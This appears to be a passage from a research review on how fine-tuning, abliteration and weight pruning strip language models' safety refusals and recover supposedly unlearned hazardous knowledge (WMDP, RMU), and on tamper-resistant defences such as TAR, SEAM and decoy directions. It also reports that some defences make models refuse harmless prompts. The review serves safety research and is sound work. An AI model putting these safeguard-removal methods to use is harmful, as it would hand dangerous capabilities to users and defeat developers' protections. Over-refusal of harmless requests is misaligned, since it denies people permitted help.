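Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca alone raised its harmfulness rate to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues mixed in safety examples, which works rather like adding a retain set, the rate was about 20%, still well above the rate before fine-tuning.

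### Shallow alignment

It's strange that an attack with ten examples could undo safety training, which uses far more. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Refusals tend to start the same way. Llama-2 7B's chat model began its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, was forced to begin its answers with a refusal phrase, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%, depending on the phrase. A base model learns from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to give instructions, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the model start with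 such a phrase.

To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions, one token at a time, on a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ p · log(p / q)

For each possible next token, p is the probability from the safety-trained model and q is the probability from the base model. If there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one model and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, the divergence D is about 1.76. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in one and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, D is about 0.02. In the Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tested, D was much higher over the first few tokens of an answer than later on.

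This matters because the probability of an answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. If a harmful answer's opening has a probability of 0.001 and the rest has a probability of 0.8 once the opening is there, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0008 and will almost never appear. Raising the opening's probability to 0.9 raises the whole answer's to 0.72, even though the model is no more likely to continue harmfully once it has begun.

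Fine-tuning on harmful answers is very effective at raising the probability of their opening tokens, because training pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. The loss at each token is −log p, which is 6.9 for an opening token with a probability of 0.001 but only 0.2 for a later token with a probability of 0.8. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on harmful examples, its probabilities for the first few tokens changed the most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

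They then tested the explanation by penalizing changes to the model's predictions during fine-tuning, much more strongly over the first five tokens than over the rest. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. This is good evidence that much of the safety training's effect depends on the opening tokens. The penalty is less useful for protecting open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can leave it out, but a company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose it.

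Safety training can be made less shallow. Standard training examples never show a model starting a harmful answer and then stopping, so Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on examples that do. When they started an answer with five tokens of harmful text, the original model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the retrained model's safety training, though often less completely than with the original.

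Newer training methods may extend safety training deeper into a response without such examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged order of training with standard direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the staged order suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. However, strong suppression of unsafe text in response to prompts doesn't necessarily mean strong resistance to fine-tuning.

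A model may also recognize harm even when it does not refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal states at certain special tokens distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer goes on.

### "Refusal unlearning"

*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on specially prepared but harmless data lowered safety scores in all 16 models tested, three of them commercial. The safety score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge labels safe.

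Since ordinary harmless data already erodes refusals, the important comparison is with plain fine-tuning on the same data without the special preparation. Some of the results are:

| Model and test | Before | After plain fine-tuning | After "refusal unlearning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 94.4% | 88.5% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Sorry-Bench | 78.9% | 34.8% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AdvBench | 96.0% | 67.3% | 46.5% |
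| Qwen2-7B, Sorry-Bench | 53.6% | 35.7% | 47.7% |

Guo and colleagues use the first row to show how little of the loss comes from plain fine-tuning, which accounts for only about 6 of the 61 points lost there. But on Sorry-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions, plain fine-tuning accounts for 44 of the same model's 65 lost points. It also accounts for more than half of the loss in the 70B model, and it damaged Qwen2-7B more than the special method did. The special preparation usually makes the damage worse, often much worse, but a good deal of it comes from fine-tuning alone.

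*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), supports this with its own experiments, which tested attacks under uniform conditions. Purely harmless examples could compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. The attacks' effectiveness depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with its size.

### Is this unlearning in reverse?

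Guo and colleagues carried out "refusal unlearning" with ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of the answers in the training data. Despite the name, they did not use a method for removing hazardous knowledge.

Guo and colleagues use no forget loss. Their data consists of answers the model should learn to produce, and this weakens its refusals. They say they define no retain set, because they weren't trying to preserve the model's general usefulness. Some models, such as gpt-oss, became substantially worse at writing database queries, though the Gemma 2 models mostly kept that ability.

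So Guo and colleagues use the name and aim of unlearning more than its algorithm. Even the aim is different under Yoon and colleagues' strict definition, which requires a model close to one that had never seen the refusal examples. Guo and colleagues test only whether the model answers harmful requests.

The pruning study by Wei and colleagues looks more like unlearning, although it doesn't use the name. Its harmful requests and refusals serve as a forget set, its ordinary instructions as a retain set, and the subtraction balances the two. But the scores come from compression research, and researchers could have invented the method without any earlier work on unlearning.

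This makes it hard to blame unlearning research for these attacks. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues, and separately Lermen and colleagues, had already removed most refusals with ordinary fine-tuning. Withholding fine-tuning would also stop people from adapting models to legitimate work. Wei and colleagues similarly defend publishing their own method by arguing that it doesn't make removing safeguards much cheaper, because fine-tuning was already cheap.

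Unlearning research could still help an attacker in a narrower way, because a better retain loss might produce a more capable stripped model. Retain losses are designed to limit damage to the rest of the model when one thing is removed, and such damage is a weakness of the method that Guo and colleagues used. But Lermen and colleagues ended nearly all of a 70B model's refusals without lowering its MMLU score, so for at least some models there was little damage to prevent.

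## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and getting it back

The most obvious protective use of removal methods is to delete hazardous knowledge, so that an attacker gains little by stripping a model's refusals. Much of this research uses the same set of questions to measure progress.

### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants worked out how someone might use a language model to develop a weapon, then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. Developing the set cost over $200,000. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public dataset.

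A public test of weapons knowledge could itself teach people about weapons, so the questions cover material close to dangerous knowledge, such as the research that precedes it. The researchers removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive, but kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private check. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones.

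Li, Pan and colleagues treat a low score as more informative than a high one. A model that fails the test probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, whereas a model that passes may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. But a low score shows a lack of knowledge only if the model gives the answers it knows, and unlearning can stop it from doing so.

### How RMU works

The same paper introduced an unlearning method, in a version called contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT). Later papers mostly discuss representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The two push activations towards different targets, although *Exploration Hacking* treats them as two names for one method.

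RMU starts with a forget set of documents about hazardous biology or hacking and a retain set of ordinary Wikipedia text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, write its loss in a form equivalent to this:

L_forget = average of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

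L = L_forget + α · L_retain

M_new(t) is the activation that the model being trained produces for token t, and M_old(t) is the frozen copy's activation for the same token. The vector u is random and stays fixed throughout training, and c sets its size. The double bars mean the length of a vector, so each term is a squared distance. α has the same role as λ in the general unlearning formula.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and c·u is (6, 8). A token in a hazardous document has the activation (1, 3), which is 5 away from the target in each number, so L_forget is 25 + 25 = 50. Training moves this activation to (5, 7), which lowers L_forget to 2. It also shifts an activation on Wikipedia text from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1), which makes L_retain 0.25. If α is 100, this adds 25 to the total loss, which still falls from 50 to 27. If the Wikipedia activation had shifted by 1, the penalty would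 have been 100 and the total would have risen to 102.

After enough of this training, the model processes ordinary text almost as before. On hazardous text, its later layers receive something close to noise, and the model writes gibberish.

CUT's target for each token is that token's old activation plus a multiple of a vector that points from expert to novice. The researchers get this vector by telling the model once that it is a novice in a subject and once that it is an expert, then subtracting the expert activation from the novice activation.

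### The original results

Li, Pan and colleagues tested CUT on two open-weight models that were among the best of their size at the time:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

On the biology questions, Zephyr's score fell from about 40 points above chance to about 4, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only 1.5 points. None of the three older unlearning methods tested did nearly as well. One left the biology score at 59.5% but cut the MMLU score to 45.2%. RMU also lowered the biology score sharply with little loss on MMLU. When Łucki and colleagues tested the published RMU version of Zephyr, it scored 29.9% on biology, compared with 64.4% for the original, and lost one point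 on MMLU.

The MMLU average hides sharp drops in Zephyr's virology and computer security scores, because its scores in subjects such as college biology and college computer science held steady. Wikipedia text contains little information about where harmless virology ends and hazardous virology begins, so the retain set could not protect the harmless part. The researchers had collected retain sets closer to the subject, but CUT worked better without them because those sets tended to restore the knowledge the model was supposed to forget. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

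They also looked for signs that the knowledge was still there. Linear classifiers trained on the altered models' activations did only slightly better than chance at finding the right answers. An automated search for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but failed against the altered version after 2,500. However, the jailbreak search was tested on only one biology question and one cyber question, and a different attack might still work.

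Li, Pan and colleagues had hosted models in mind, where users see the model's text but not its weights. They suggested that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security professionals. Open-weight developers can't do this, because every user gets the same weights.

### Recovering the knowledge

Łucki and colleagues asked whether the kinds of attack that defeat refusals would also bring back unlearned knowledge. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. Two had gone through unlearning, one with RMU and the other with negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent. The third had only learned to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics, through direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training.

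| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | After brief harmless fine-tuning | MMLU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

The fine-tuning used ten examples from the retain set, which by definition does not contain the hazardous material. Ten harmless examples cannot teach a model dangerous virology, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights. With 1,000 examples from the same set, all three versions recovered completely.

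Attacks that add no information can also bring the knowledge back. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its biology score to 54.0%. Removing certain directions from its activations, much as directional ablation removes refusals, raised the score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score. In this comparison, RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training. NPO was the hardest to reverse, though it lowered the MMLU score by six points.

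These scores treat the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, out of four, as its answer, even if the model would not have generated it. This is a good way to find hidden knowledge, but it overstates how useful the recovered model is. Some prompt attacks on the RMU model restored many correct choices but not its ability to hold a sensible conversation. Łucki and colleagues still conclude that existing unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge, as safety training does.

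Other methods have the same weakness. Łucki and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2024), who tested eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, against existing attacks and found every technique susceptible to some extent.

### Did the information leave the weights?

Fine-tuning is an imperfect test of whether unlearning deleted knowledge. A model that answers correctly after training on a thousand hazardous documents may have recovered knowledge it still had, or it may have just learned the answers from those documents. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that distinguishes between the two.

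They start from a strict definition. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, the weights should look no different, apart from random variation in training, from those of a model that had learned and then unlearned the other year. In mathematical terms:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the true answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If it is zero, no method could recover the answer from the weights.

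Nobody can measure this directly for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They take a collection of facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and make a model unlearn all of them. Then they retrain the model on most of the facts and test it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the remaining facts, retraining on the others would not bring them back. But if unlearning had only trained the model to suppress answers of this kind, retraining might undo that suppression in general, and the model would give correct answers about the remaining facts again.

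They mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. Their facts came from historical dates, MMLU and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They counted only unlearning after which the model had lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. In every case, the retrained model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

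This percentage slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scored 62% after recovery, the ratio would be 89%. But a model with no knowledge left would still score 25% by guessing, for a ratio of 36%. Subtracting those 25 points from both scores leaves 37 of 45 points recovered, or 82%. Correcting for guesses therefore doesn't change the conclusion that most of the information stayed in the weights.

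Deeb and Roger also tested facts that the model had learned late, by fine-tuning it on made-up people's birth years and then making it unlearn them. Their results suggest that tests on such facts overestimate how robust unlearning is, since information from pretraining is harder to remove. This is a problem for defenders, who mostly want to remove knowledge from pretraining. The result also fits the idea that refusals, which a model learns late, are easier to take out, although the experiment tested facts rather than refusals.

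### Why RMU and refusal training fail alike

The losses used in refusal training and RMU don't measure what knowledge the weights store. Refusal training rewards the model for declining, and RMU rewards it for having noisy activations on hazardous text. The model can reduce either loss by learning to recognise a dangerous topic and then interfering with its own answer. This takes a much smaller change than removing knowledge spread through billions of weights, so training tends to produce it first.

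RMU does seem to work this way. Łucki and colleagues describe it as very sensitive to keywords and close to an on-off switch, because a hazardous concept in a prompt distorts the activations for every later token. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise the model injects when it detects a hazardous context.

Noise can hide information without destroying it. Suppose two facts produce the activations (1, 3) and (2, 1), and the altered model adds (60, 80) to both, giving (61, 83) and (62, 81). Later layers rescale their input, so the large shared part makes the difference between the facts too small to use. But that difference is still (1, −2), and removing the shared part makes the facts usable again. Real models are messier, but this mechanism would explain why removing a few directions was so effective against RMU.

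It also explains why reversal is cheap: an attacker only has to disable the part that interferes, and that part is small.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, try to rule out this shortcut during unlearning. In their account, standard methods turn weights that previously did little into suppressors, which form an "inhibitory shell" around intact knowledge. To find the weights that could become suppressors, they compute

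A = w · ∂(log p)/∂w

where w is a weight and p is the probability of the harmful text. The SNIP score used in pruning comes from the same kind of product but ignores the sign. Here the sign matters. If A is positive, the weight promotes the harmful text, and unlearning may change it. If A is zero or negative, the method divides any change to the weight by a large number, so training can hardly turn it into a new suppressor. A second restriction protects weights that matter for the retain set.

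In Qwen2.5-3B, the new method reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 30.9%, and retraining on a fifth of the forget set raised it only to 31.5%. After plain gradient ascent, retraining raised accuracy from 36.7% to 42.3%. An older method called CIR did nearly as well as the new one, with accuracy rising from 31.4% to 32.3%. The new method uses CIR's forget loss for hazardous facts, so most of its improvement over gradient ascent may come from that loss rather than from the ban on suppressors.

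Li, Li and colleagues apply the same two restrictions to hazardous facts and to unsafe answers, such as responses to harmful instructions, but use a different forget loss for each. The loss for facts disrupts the model's internal representations, while the loss for unsafe answers uses gradient ascent on the harmful text. Removing knowledge and removing behaviour are thus different tasks that can use mostly the same unlearning method.

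### Compression can undo unlearning

Unlearning can also fail without an attacker. People who run models on their own machines often use 4-bit quantization, which rounds each weight to one of 16 levels and cuts memory use by about three quarters. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites work presented at a 2025 conference in which this rounding restored up to 83% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

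They attribute this to how small the changes are. In Llama-3.1-8B, they put the narrowest gap between rounding levels at about 0.00084. They estimate that if unlearning spreads its changes over all 8 billion weights and doesn't harm the retain set, it can change each weight by only about 0.0000022, roughly 380 times less than that gap. A weight of 0.0101 that becomes 0.0101022 will almost always round to the same level as before. A few weights are so close to a boundary between levels that even a tiny change makes them round differently, so rounding should lose some of the unlearning but not all of it.

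Sadhu and colleagues found roughly this in their own tests. Compression restored up to 5 percentage points of accuracy according to the paper's abstract, or 6 to 7 according to its introduction. Both figures are much smaller than 83%, though the 83% may not measure the same thing. Unlearning methods that survived compression usually did so because they had changed the model very little, with an average drop of 1.6 points on the forget set.

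Their remedy, MANSU, locates the layers that contribute most to the hazardous answers, then changes only about 3% of the model's weights. It enlarges any change that would otherwise disappear in rounding. On WMDP's biology questions, compression lowered the altered model's accuracy by another 4 points instead of raising it. Its MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original, although the researchers had defined success as staying within 2.

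The researchers also claim that MANSU deletes knowledge rather than merely suppressing it. Their evidence is a score for how much the connections behind the hazardous answers have changed, where 0 means no change and about 1 means that the model has stopped using them as before. MANSU scored 1.14, but editing a randomly chosen part of the model, equal in size, scored 0.74. A high score is therefore weak evidence of deletion, and the researchers say that it needs support from a second measure. It is also easier for unlearning to survive compression than deliberate retraining.

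### Sparing harmless science

CUT's damage to a model's knowledge of virology and computer security is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use the model for vaccine research or to defend a network. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to avoid this damage with the same kind of projection used in concept erasure. Here the projection protects knowledge instead of removing it, by keeping unlearning away from the directions the model uses for harmless science.

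The method collects activations on harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones, such as how to check a security patch rather than how to exploit the flaw. It finds the directions that account for 95% of the variation in these activations and builds a projection P that removes them. It then replaces any change ΔW to a weight matrix with ΔW·P.

If harmless science used only the direction (0.6, 0.8), then P would turn a harmless activation such as (3, 4) into (0, 0), and the change to the weights would not affect how the model processes it. The activation (5, 0) would become (3.2, −2.4), so unlearning could still affect it. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, harmless questions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, leaving 92% for unlearning.

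The method protects harmless knowledge very well. Accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 100% in one version and at or above 99.6% in another. The method removes hazardous capability much less consistently. One version cut harmful compliance from 22.5% to 3.9% in Qwen3.5-4B but only from 30.6% to 23.3% in Gemma-3-4B. The other barely lowered Gemma's score on WMDP's cyber questions, from 41.1% to 39.1%.

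Ronchetti also reports that the altered models resisted 100 steps of retraining on hazardous text, whereas an unprotected version of the method lost half its effect within 30 steps. This result is encouraging for Qwen but less informative about models that had unlearned little to begin with.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes another projection method, which scored lower than RMU on WMDP's biology and cyber questions and slightly higher on MMLU. The tests used two small, older models, one of them Zephyr-7B. Such comparisons show that the trade-off between forgetting and general ability is improving, but not whether the knowledge is gone, because RMU also had excellent scores until people tried to reverse it.

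Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless knowledge it has kept. This limits precise unlearning, because a method that spares more of the related science leaves more of that knowledge in the model.

In principle, distillation could turn suppression into something closer to deletion. A developer would first suppress the hazardous knowledge, then train a new model to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. Knowledge that never appears in those outputs would have no obvious way into the new weights, so an attacker would have little to uncover. But distillation takes far more compute than an edit, because the new model has to learn everything else again. Anything that leaks through the suppression could also be copied.

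### Could unlearning weaken refusals?

Barez and colleagues also object that removing hazardous knowledge can create blind spots. A model that has lost its knowledge of a kind of security flaw might fail to detect it in new code. Unlearning could also weaken refusals, another safeguard, since a model has to recognise that a request is dangerous before it can decline it for that reason.

Barez and colleagues argue for this but don't test it experimentally. The most relevant supporting evidence is that CUT damaged the model's knowledge of virology and computer security. A model that has lost introductory computer security may well be worse at telling a diagnostic script from an attack. But Li, Pan and colleagues measured how well the model answered exam questions, not how often it refused.

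There is also some evidence against the objection. After RMU, a model produces noise because it detects hazardous text, so it can evidently still recognise such text. Recognising danger also usually takes less knowledge than causing it. Most people would know that a request for help making a nerve agent is dangerous without knowing any of the chemistry. The pruning and refusal-direction studies suggest that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate in models, though they don't show how much technical knowledge this recognition needs.

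The objection is more convincing for requests whose danger only an expert would see, such as a series of laboratory questions that each look routine. It is also stronger against unlearning that deletes knowledge than against RMU, which leaves most of it in place. Settling the question would require comparing how often a model refuses such requests before and after deletion.

A missed refusal would often do little harm in that case, because a model without the knowledge couldn't give much help. But the user can sometimes supply what the model lacks, for instance by pasting in a dangerous protocol and asking why a step keeps failing. The model might then have enough general skill to help but too little knowledge of the subject to recognize that it should refuse.

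## Tamper-resistant safeguards tested against refusal removal

Fine-tuning can undo both refusals and unlearning, so some researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand it. Others have used the methods for removing refusals to train models whose refusals are harder to remove.

### Simulating the attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Then they repeatedly fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, measure how safe the attacked copy is, and adjust the original so that the next attacked copy should be safer. The quantity they minimize is

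L = λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low if the attacked copy is still safe, and it is averaged over several different attacks. L_retain penalizes damage to ordinary abilities. The full objective is close to the unlearning objective, except that the first term is computed after an attack.

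Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of fine-tuning may not be feasible, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights.

The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. For hazardous knowledge, rewarding a high prediction error in the attacked copy made the attacker's error jump in the first few steps, but it soon fell again, so an attacker would only have had to keep training. Rewarding uncertainty about the next token eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated run. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues used the direct preference optimization loss, which falls as the attacked copy becomes more likely to refuse and less likely to answer harmfully.

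"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and reported that it resisted hundreds of training steps. The paper didn't claim that TAR would stop other kinds of attack.

### Making harmful fine-tuning backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Their method, SEAM, relies on gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. SEAM minimizes the cosine similarity between two gradients:

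L_sd = (g_harm · g_benign) / (‖g_harm‖ ‖g_benign‖)

g_harm is the gradient on harmful examples and g_benign is the gradient on ordinary ones. L_sd is lowest, at −1, when the two point in exactly opposite directions. Any step that improves the model's harmful answers then makes its ordinary answers worse.

Suppose g_harm is (1, 0) and g_benign is (−0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is −0.8. A small training step on harmful data might change the weights by (−0.1, 0). This lowers the loss on harmful examples by about 0.1 and raises the loss on ordinary ones by about 0.08.

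A short attack might still finish before it does much damage to the model. SEAM therefore also uses gradient ascent on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. A third term trains the model on refusals, which Wang and colleagues found preserved its usefulness better than training on ordinary answers. They report that weak attacks left the model mostly harmless and strong attacks made it useless, while people could still fine-tune the protected model for legitimate tasks.

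### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM both prepare a model for an attacker who trains it on harmful data. Abliteration involves no such training, since it projects the refusal direction out of the weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried it on versions of Llama-3.1-8B protected by each method. Their attack success rates before and after abliteration were:

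| Set of harmful requests | No safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made hardly any difference on AdvBench or HarmBench. This makes sense because following the gradient on harmful examples sets off its trap, and abliteration doesn't use gradients. TAR did much better. Kuo and colleagues also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue, but it had little effect on these 8B models.

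The scoring favours the attacker because Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any version answered it harmfully. If each version independently gave harmful answers to a random 4% of requests, 98% of requests would count as successes. The figures before abliteration come from a single attempt.

For SEAM, the number of attempts explains little of the result. When the researchers picked one edit using a separate set of requests, it succeeded on 84% of AdvBench and 58% of BeaverTails, but only 8% of HarmBench. Ten such edits raised the HarmBench rate to 93%. The number of attempts matters much more for TAR. One chosen edit succeeded on 30% of AdvBench and 6% of BeaverTails, the latter barely above the rate with no attack.

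TAR's figures also differ within the paper. A second table gives 68% instead of 62% for AdvBench and 77% instead of 33% for HarmBench, although both tables are supposed to report the same search. In a BeaverTails test with another judge model, the rate against TAR was 83% instead of 26%. The rate for the unprotected model also rose, from 85% to 99%, so the judge was probably stricter. Abliteration clearly worked against TAR to some extent, but how well it worked remains uncertain.

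TAR also reduced the model's general ability. The protected model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original and 63.0% for SEAM. Guessing gives 25%, so TAR removed nearly half of the original model's lead over guessing. Some of the protected model's apparent resistance may just be a loss of ability. But Kuo and colleagues trained this version themselves, and Tamirisa and colleagues might have got a better one.

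A safeguard tuned to one removal method can thus fail against another, and defences against abliteration can also fail against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues built a defence that lowered abliteration's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 99% to 65%, but harmful fine-tuning succeeded about as often with the defence (76.8%) as without it (76.6%).

Like ordinary safety training, all of these safeguards leave hazardous knowledge in the weights for anyone who gets around the refusals.

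### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Kuo and colleagues' defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), uses directional ablation during training. They find the layer where removing the refusal direction most increases the likelihood of harmful text. They remove the direction there, then adjust the weights so that the ablated model becomes worse at producing that text. Another loss term trains the intact model to refuse.

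On a small Gemma model, ART cut abliteration's success rate on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding ART to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. But with ART alone, the Gemma model refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, similar defence. The method repeatedly recomputes the refusal direction during training, removes it from the activations, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The aim is to make the model rely on other signals. According to Young, this cut the success rate of ablation from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B.

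Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, later tested this defence and several others on the same model. They used standard directional ablation and Heretic, a public tool that searches automatically for an effective edit. The last column shows how many harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts each model still answered:

| Defence | Success of standard ablation | Success of Heretic | Harmless prompts answered |
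|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

Refusal-feature adversarial training stopped standard ablation but did almost nothing against the Heretic tool. The trained model also refused about two in five harmless prompts, so excessive refusal may explain part of its resistance to standard ablation. Circuit breakers and RepBend, which retrain a model to change how it represents harmful content, resisted Heretic much better.

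Young cites two more defences that train models to refuse more robustly. Xie and colleagues (2025) randomly removed the refusal direction during fine-tuning, which forced the model to rebuild its refusals and cut attack success by about 95%. Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025) trained models on extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models. Extending refusals makes sense given the finding that safety training mostly changes the opening of an answer.

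The evidence for both defences is rather narrow. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, surveyed tests of earlier defences. Xie and colleagues used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Abu Shairah and colleagues used three with 2 to 7 billion. Each team tested against only one form of abliteration. Given the results for refusal-feature adversarial training, it would be unwise to assume that either defence would withstand an automated search.

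### Decoy directions

Muhamed and colleagues tried to make an attacker find the wrong direction, without changing the refusal mechanism itself. They rewrote a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests produce a large signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. This decoy dominates the difference in means that abliteration usually starts from.

Suppose refusal contributes 1 to that difference and the decoy contributes 10 in a perpendicular direction. The attacker's direction then has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with refusal. Muhamed and colleagues proved more generally that this similarity is at most the strength of the refusal signal divided by the strength of the whole difference. A bound on directions doesn't by itself guarantee that the model will still refuse, so they also trained the decoy on simulated attacks. On Llama-3-8B, random decoys lowered the attack success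 rate only from 85.1% to 72.3%, while trained ones lowered it to 1.8%.

Each training run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor and leaves nearly all of the model's weights unchanged. The method held standard ablation below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison.

It is vulnerable to an attacker who keeps estimating and removing new directions, whose success rate on Llama-3-8B rose to 65% in the worst case. The trained defences were also vulnerable, with worst-case success rates of 58% against RepBend, 60% against refusal-feature adversarial training and 75% against circuit breakers.

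Adding more decoys doesn't necessarily solve this. If the total strength of the signal is fixed and shared equally among k decoys, each has 1/√k the strength of a single decoy, so each of four is half as strong. In one test, going from one group of decoys to four raised the success rate of simple ablation from 10% to 27%. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and has no copy from before the decoys were added.

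### Erasing the difference but keeping the refusals

INSEP, the defence by Brugere and colleagues, comes closest to turning concept erasure into a safeguard. Erasing the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the ordinary way tends to remove refusals too. INSEP reduces that difference along the refusal direction while training the model to behave as before, so refusals have to depend on something that the attacker's projection doesn't remove.

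To measure the difference, Brugere and colleagues project each activation onto the refusal direction and calculate

d = (m_harm − m_benign)² / (v_harm + v_benign)

where m is the average of a group's projected values and v is their variance. If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, d is 16/2 = 8. Moving the averages to 3.2 and 2.8 lowers d to 0.08. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't help, because it would reduce the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

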